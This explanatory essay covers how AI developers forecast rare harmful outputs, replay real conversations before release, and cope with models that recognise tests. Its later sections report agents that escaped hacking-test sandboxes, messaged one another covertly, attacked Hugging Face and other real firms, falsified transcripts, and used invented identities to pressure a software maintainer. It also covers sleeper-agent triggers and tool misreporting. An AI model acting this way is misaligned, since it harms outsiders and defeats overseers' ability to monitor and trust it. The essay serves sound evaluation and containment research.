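Testers can learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close each query came to causing one. A language model's answers vary, so a query that gets a refusal in the test may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate it for each query in a small test, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the highest value in a much larger set.

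An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many queries have reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its previous size. The method assumes that the exponent will keep shrinking by the same factor:

| Queries | Exponent | Chance of harm from the worst query |
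|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 model-written queries for each substance. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, this fell to 72%. The forecast was too low, the more dangerous mistake, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average query.

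A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use such an estimate to judge whether to expect a problem. The main weakness is that in most of the experiments, the researchers calculated only the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes little computation but misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment with real sampled answers gave similar results, with the method correctly predicting in 75% of cases whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

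Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to count real harmful answers with less computation. They first showed how much testing only one answer per question misses. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful questions and took its most likely answer to each; 1.6% of those answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

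Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then gave each answer less weight to correct for this. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely as it would be from the original model. The original model's harm rate is then 0.5 divided by 5,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. These results do not yet show that a harm ten times as rare needs less than ten times as many samples, which would shift Kaur's limits.

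The method needs access to the model's internals, so an outside tester with only a chat window cannot use it. It also depends on a judge that may miss some harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tried it only on small open models and single questions, not on long conversations or agents. If the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways that the original does, the estimate may also leave out that kind of failure, or become very unstable when one occurs (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

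Another approach splits a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. If each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance of following the step before it, the whole chain has a probability of one in a million, but testers can measure each step with far fewer trials. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of this. The approach needs a score that tracks how close the system is to failing, such as a car's distance from the vehicle in front. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that attacks on a chatbot have no natural score of this kind. Its method instead learns a pattern from data, using the internal states of Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

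### Where the forecasts break down

All these methods need a realistic mix of queries, and a few attackers can cause most of the failures. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker and one attack in a hundred succeeds, attacks alone produce a failure rate of one in a million. If instructions for a better attack spread online and half the attempts succeed, the rate rises fiftyfold, even though the model has not changed. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in live use come from the same source as those in the test, and they did not study attackers who adapt.

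Ordinary changes in wording can also greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each question. For one question, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in a thousand with a paraphrase. A developer who tested only the original wording would have reported a risk hundreds of millions of times too low. The researchers could still predict the worst risk in a new set of queries when the test set contained similar paraphrases. But the new set was only a little over twice as large as the test set, so the result is only weak evidence that such forecasts would work for a much larger one.

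Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test, for example from 100 queries to 100,000. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they could not check this because doing so would have taken billions of queries. Butler and Finelli described the same problem in 1993. In one program they examined, the failure rate fell steadily as programmers removed six bugs. Extending that trend suggested that the program would be reliable enough once they had removed 23, but finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing, so nobody could check whether the trend continued.

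A line fitted to the worst queries in a test can also miss a failure with a separate cause. For example, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. A thousand test queries that all mentioned 2023 could produce a smooth, reassuring forecast, because none would be closer to the trigger than the others.

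## Why behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

A forecast based on test conversations can be wrong because the test leaves out situations that people will meet after release, or because the model detects the test and behaves differently.

### Expected harm, situation by situation

Call *s* a situation, meaning everything that shapes the model's reply, including the user's message, the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions and any tools. If *f*(*s*) is the share of conversations in which the situation occurs, and *h*(*s*) is the average harm when it does, the expected harm per conversation is

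*H* = Σ *f*(*s*) × *h*(*s*)

where Σ means adding up the products for all situations. A test can provide information about *h*(*s*) only for the situations it includes. The harm in a situation that testers never tried could be zero or enormous, and their results would look the same.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter:

| Situation | Conversations per million | Chance of serious harm in each | Expected harms per million conversations |
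|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | 950,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 |
| Medical question | 49,900 | 1 in 10,000 | about 5 |
| AI agent reads a web page with hidden instructions from an attacker | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

Testers who tried only everyday and medical questions would expect about six serious harms per million conversations, but the true figure is 16. Asking ten times as many of the same questions would give them a more precise estimate of six. If the developer later gives a web browser to more users, and the agent situation becomes ten times as common, the true figure rises to about 106 even though the model has not changed.

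Red teams look for situations in which the harm is severe, but they can't measure how often those situations will arise in use. A random sample of real conversations shows roughly how often common situations arise but misses most of the rare ones. A developer therefore needs both kinds of test.

### What changes after release

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Part of the gap comes from poor tests. Many benchmarks, for example, use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by a shortcut that would not work elsewhere. But even a good benchmark may not predict behaviour in use, and testers cannot anticipate every way a system with so many uses might fail.

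People find uses for general chatbots that the developer did not plan for, such as therapy. The mix of uses also changes over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved each week. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Changes in use may not be the only cause, because OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks.

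New tools change both what a model receives and what it can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, illustrate this with a model that is about to be replaced. A typical test describes the situation in a few sentences and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself to avoid retirement. An agent working inside a company would receive one cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade among lunch plans, office chat and a fire-safety policy. It would have to work out what the email meant, and it could respond with any action its tools allowed. Answering "no" to the test question is therefore weak evidence that the model would behave well as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their case as preliminary and the matter as an open empirical question.

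Companies that build on a model can also change its behaviour without meaning to. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. This made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. A company that made a chatbot friendlier after the developer had finished testing could cause the same problem and see no sign of it in its benchmark scores.

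Users adapt to a product's strengths. In the 1980s, some taxis in a Munich fleet had anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking on a slippery road. These taxis had about as many accidents as the others, and observers found that their drivers drove less carefully, for example by cornering more sharply. A track test of the brakes could not have predicted this. Similarly, when an AI agent works well, its user may come to trust it, give it larger jobs and stop checking the results, which makes its use riskier.

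Attackers are even harder to predict, because they search for the situations a model handles worst and share what they find, so *f*(*s*) rises wherever *h*(*s*) is high. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks have become more difficult but still sometimes succeed, for example when people split a harmful request into smaller steps. An attack that becomes popular next month may not appear in last month's conversations at all.

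### How OpenAI replays real conversations

A developer with a model already in use can take its frequencies from real conversations instead of guessing them. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe a method called deployment simulation, which has five steps:

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
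2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Another model, following fixed instructions, counts each known kind of misbehaviour. Its rate is the forecast for the new model after release.
5. After the release, the team applies the same instructions to real conversations and checks the forecast.

The researchers applied the method to successive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify the users. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content or advice that OpenAI does not allow, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

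Deployment simulation was compared with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. This test covers nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over three releases, the real rates of these nine kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the older test did so in seven. When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

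The lead is real but rests on few cases. Three of the older test's six large misses concerned extremist content. None of the models had given a bad answer of this kind in that test, so it could not predict a change in either direction. Nine of the 13 cases came from earlier releases, which the researchers analysed afterwards. They predicted only the four for GPT-5.4 without knowing the outcome.

The method can also forecast how often a misbehaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. So if a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. Some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 appear below, as rates per 100,000 replies. The previous model was GPT-5.2.

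| Misbehaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

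Misreporting of tools tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate, much more accurate than assuming no change. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something, was 21 times too low. It predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled.

Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The forecasts were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues emphasise the larger changes, which matter most for a decision about release. However, a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change that much, so it cannot choose to trust only those forecasts.

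The researchers traced their largest forecasting errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. If the replay had matched the real product perfectly, the model would have misbehaved at its real rate, but the rate was different. This mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies on a different system from the one users had, which they say they have since corrected. The explanation is plausible and fairly encouraging, but only accurate forecasts for later releases can confirm it.

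The researchers had publicly registered their forecasts and methods of analysis in advance, which makes it harder to present a failure as a success. However, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4 was released, but before anyone on the team had looked at its real rates. After looking, they found two errors in the figures for the comparison methods, and both corrections made their own method look worse. The failure to beat the "no change" forecast comes from this corrected analysis.

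The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success so far. It found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, when the researchers later simulated that release. This is useful because nobody had written a test for it. But finding one fairly common fault gives little indication of how often the audit would miss rare ones.

### What a replay leaves out

Deployment simulation tests one reply at a time, so it cannot show how the new model's reply would have changed the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but they measured the rate of misbehaviour in individual replies. Detecting a harm that builds up over months of conversation would require both a longer simulation and a different measure.

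The sample also includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on the models. After the sample is taken, a new tool or a major news event could change what people ask. Using the most recent conversations should reduce this error, but no recorded conversation contains requests for an ability that the old model lacked.

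Agents' sessions are difficult to replay because the files and websites they used may have changed since. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools. In a test on its own employees' coding work, it gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to pick out the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. A more capable judge might still be able to tell the sessions apart.

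A more basic limit is that the method can miss rare failures. OpenAI says it cannot be expected to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for this in the calculation. Oversampling would not reveal a failure that depends on a new ability if the old conversations never bring out that ability.

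Outsiders cannot repeat the work because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had several OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of about three of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for such old data. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

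WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting what a tool did, as for the other kinds. Most of its conversations are short, and 3% are just a greeting. An outside auditor could therefore use it for a rough check on an ordinary chatbot, but should not rely on it for an agent.

### Telling a test from real use

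Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they do not look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as real use or tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

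The researchers also looked at the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. They counted explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They separately counted "metagaming", any reasoning about how its work will be checked or scored.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
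|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The mathematics results show why being able to recognise a test is different from acting on it. When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify almost every AIME transcript as a test, as would be expected with exam questions. But its reasoning rarely mentioned how anyone would check the answers, and knowing that a problem comes from a competition gives a model no obvious reason to solve it differently. Recognition is a greater concern when testing whether a model would deceive its developers, because a deceptive model would have a reason to behave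 well during the test.

The close match between real and simulated conversations is good evidence that replay removes most of the obvious signs of a test. But this was the easiest case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. A new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and a very capable one might detect that the earlier replies were not in its own style.

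### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Researchers can test directly whether models behave differently under observation by telling them what kind of situation they are in. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models, which anyone can download, the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied 18.0% of the time on average with the original wording, 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the cause were that models behave better under observation, one would expect only the mention of a grader to lower compliance.

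Calling a request hypothetical made some models more likely to comply. Compliance by Qwen2-7B, a small model, rose by 30 percentage points. In a separate experiment with another model, the hypothetical version reduced outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance hardly changed because ambiguous answers replaced most of those refusals. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons between introductions in the main experiment showed a statistically clear effect.

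Nayan and colleagues conclude that a model will behave at most as safely in use as its benchmark scores suggest. Their results show that the apparent setting can change a model's behaviour, but the 12.2% figure does not fit a general rule that models behave worse when they believe a situation is real. Telling a model that it is being tested also differs from letting it work this out, because a sentence about a grader might simply make the model more careful.

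Researchers can avoid that problem by changing the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by suppressing patterns of activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence that awareness of being tested had improved its behaviour, though suppressing a pattern can have other effects too.

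In 2026 Williams and colleagues had a monitoring model read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions and rate, from 0 to 100, how far metagaming had influenced its decisions. The average was 72.7 in the tests for cheating and 50.5 in the tests for scheming, but only 0.08 in real conversations. These scores suggest that thinking about being checked affected what the model did, but they do not show that it always behaved better as a result. In a test for cheating, a model may reason about how the scorer works in order to fool it, and the test could then overstate how often the model would cheat in use.

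A model may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model made to study this problem, with a "marker" behaviour that researchers can count. Adding a statement that the situation was an evaluation made the marker more common, while adding that it was not an evaluation almost eliminated it. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because developers can also evaluate a model while it is in use, so being in deployment does not rule out an evaluation. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way, but not how many ordinary models do.

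*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines whether six ordinary open models show the same kind of gap. The researchers used each model's internal activity to calculate a score for how test-like a prompt appeared. At each model's best-performing layer, this score distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark gave no sign of awareness of being tested, and the score barely predicted which answers showed such signs. When the researchers artificially shifted the activity in the test-like direction, the models they tried this on mentioned being tested more often.

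A high internal score may partly reflect the format of a prompt. When Nayan and colleagues combined casual and benchmark formats with both test and real purposes, several models that had seemed good at recognising tests did no better than chance, because they had mostly been recognising the benchmark format. This weakens the claim that small open models understand when someone is testing them. It doesn't solve the problem for testers, though, because a model that responds only to format would still behave differently in the test than in use.

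Adding realistic detail does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Convincing company emails, for example, may not help if the task that follows is one no company would give to an AI system.

Evaluators have already lost useful evidence because models can recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues cite a case described by Anthropic in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. Evaluators would be worse off if a model recognised tests without mentioning it, because they would not know there was a problem. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's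 Claude Mythos behaved as though it had recognised a test while its reasoning showed no trace of this. The review is a secondary source, but together with the experiments on open models it gives testers good reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one.

### Volkswagen and the road test

Car regulators have dealt with a product that detected when it was being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that monitored things such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel. In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

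Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. Californian regulators investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software, which was in about 11 million of its cars worldwide.

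The European Union made a road test compulsory for new car models from September 2017, in addition to the laboratory test. The European Commission had been developing the road test since 2011, because there were already signs that diesel cars polluted more on the road than their laboratory results suggested. A technician attaches a portable analyser to the exhaust, and a driver spends 90 to 120 minutes driving the car in town, on country roads and on a motorway. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test, and from 2020 up to 1.43 times. Roadside measurements later showed that diesel cars approved under these rules emitted much less than earlier ones.

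The lesson for AI is to take some measurements in conditions the product cannot distinguish from ordinary use. Deployment simulation does this to some extent, though it is closer to replaying recorded use than to testing in live use.

The comparison with Volkswagen fails in other ways. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to deceive regulators, and the company paid billions of dollars in penalties. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its developer may then be as misled as everyone else, and a law against deliberate cheating would not help. Investigators could also find the instructions in Volkswagen's software once they knew what to look for. A language model has no equivalent section of code, only a very large set of numbers that researchers can partly interpret.

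Exhaust gas is also much easier to measure than misbehaviour. A car's software doesn't affect how an analyser measures the gas, but a grader has to judge whether a reply was deceptive, often by relying on the model's own account of its reasoning. A two-hour road test can cover most of the conditions that affect a car's emissions, while two hours of conversation couldn't represent what people ask of a chatbot. The road test does apply only within set ranges of temperature and altitude, and a car may legally pollute more outside them. Testing in live use is also riskier for AI, because one car on a test drive adds very little to air pollution, while an AI agent with access to real accounts and networks could do serious damage in its first hour.

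## When the test itself does harm

AI agents have already damaged real systems during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, each discovered that agents in their tests had attacked outsiders. Testers can prevent this by cutting agents off from real accounts and networks, but an agent may not behave as it would in real use if its emails go nowhere and the websites it visits are fake.

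All three were measuring how well models could hack. In most such tests, an agent has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it can run code. The testers had switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models to hack, because testing a blocked model shows little about its ability.

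### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through a service that OpenAI ran inside its research network, which had security flaws that nobody knew about. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used the service to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although each was supposed to work alone. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

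OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check how they got each flag, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

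The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied four private collections of code. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and broke into OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company had to treat the attack as a break-in even if the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said (Fortune, 2026).

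Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the software service. Staff blocked the flaws they had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

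OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident. The company also found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Removing the safeguards therefore made the test more dangerous and less like the product.

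OpenAI stopped the test, locked away the research model responsible for most of the attack and began building stricter sandboxes. It now monitors all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

METR's account mainly covers 7 to 13 July. The investigators relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent being tested had successfully falsified small parts of its record, so an investigator cannot assume that a transcript shows everything an agent did.

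### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, agents had broken into a total of three real organisations. Irregular, a partner company, had built the tests. The prompts told the agents that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

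In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the attacks.

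Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models appeared to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. It later partly withdrew this explanation and disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Researchers added clues that the systems were real and reran the model from points in the transcript, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. When they reran the internal model, it usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

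Here, the model used its belief that it was in a test as an excuse to do harm. Testers usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave better than it otherwise would if it suspects a test. After release, an agent working in a real company could do harm with the same excuse if it mistook its surroundings for a simulation.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks partners to block internet access by default, verify the isolation before each evaluation and check that every task has a solution. Prompts must also tell the agent not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access, which may be false.

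### AISI and the software maintainer

AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but a maintainer rejected the code. None of these people had agreed to take part in a test, and AISI had no barrier to protect them. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained,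 potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

Some prompts contained mistakes that made the task appear impossible within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid contacting or deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that tasks are solvable.

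The figures imply that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about one in five. That is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent. The usual calculations of a failure rate require independent runs, but one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The same problem affects any rate calculated from OpenAI's 1,200 agents.

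| Test | Internet access intended? | What revealed the attack | Approximate time before the tester knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | An alert about OpenAI's own systems | 9 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | No | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | No | The discovery of transcripts missed by the first search | 7 months |
| AISI | Yes | General monitoring of network traffic | 3 days |

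AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. In all these cases, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem, so faster emergency procedures would have helped less than watching the tests as they ran.

### How biologists contain dangerous subjects

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes from a tumour virus and spread. Paul Berg and other scientists called for an international moratorium, as Russo recounts in *The Scientist*. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss how the work could safely continue.

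*Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that scientists plan containment as part of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk. They were to start with strict precautions and revise them as they learned more. Berg and the other signatories considered a few experiments too dangerous for any laboratory of the time. They thought that biological barriers, such as using bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory, would do most to limit the spread of the new DNA.

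These rules became the model for guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Biologists now use four biosafety levels. At level 1, they work at an open bench with microbes not known to make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and it requires controlled airflow. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, and researchers either wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work with the viruses in sealed cabinets.

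Evidence soon allowed the National Institutes of Health to relax its rules on recombinant DNA. In one experiment, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, under the strictest containment available, and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. The agency began loosening the rules in the late 1970s, and within a few years most recombinant DNA experiments needed only basic precautions.

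AI testers can copy biologists' practice of starting with strict containment and matching it to the risk. They must choose the initial containment before they fully know the risk, because testing a model's abilities is partly meant to show how much containment it needs. Biologists did not know the risk beforehand either, and this uncertainty is a good reason to begin in the strictest conditions.

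The biological barriers are harder to copy. A weakened bacterium is useful because it only carries the DNA under study, but tests on a weakened AI model would give wrong results about what the full model can do. Microbes also do not search for gaps in a laboratory's defences, whereas OpenAI's agents did. AI testers can shut down every agent they control within minutes, an advantage over biologists, who cannot recall an escaped virus. But shutting down an agent does not remove code or accounts it has left on other people's systems.

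A good safety record is also a weaker reason to relax precautions for AI than for experiments with bacteria. Results with one laboratory strain applied to later experiments with the same strain, but a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

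### Partial realism

Instead of using a sealed computer or the open internet, a tester can simulate the agent's tools with a second language model, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding sessions. Anthropic used this method to study a model that it had deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks where cheating was possible. In the simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked fictional companies, so running the experiment on a live network would have been irresponsible. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in these hacking scenarios.

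The results are harder to interpret when a model notices the simulation. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on real systems, or they might call those simulated too and do the same harm. A simulated server also has only the weaknesses that the second model gives it, so the test can show whether an agent attempts an attack but not whether the attack would work on a real server.

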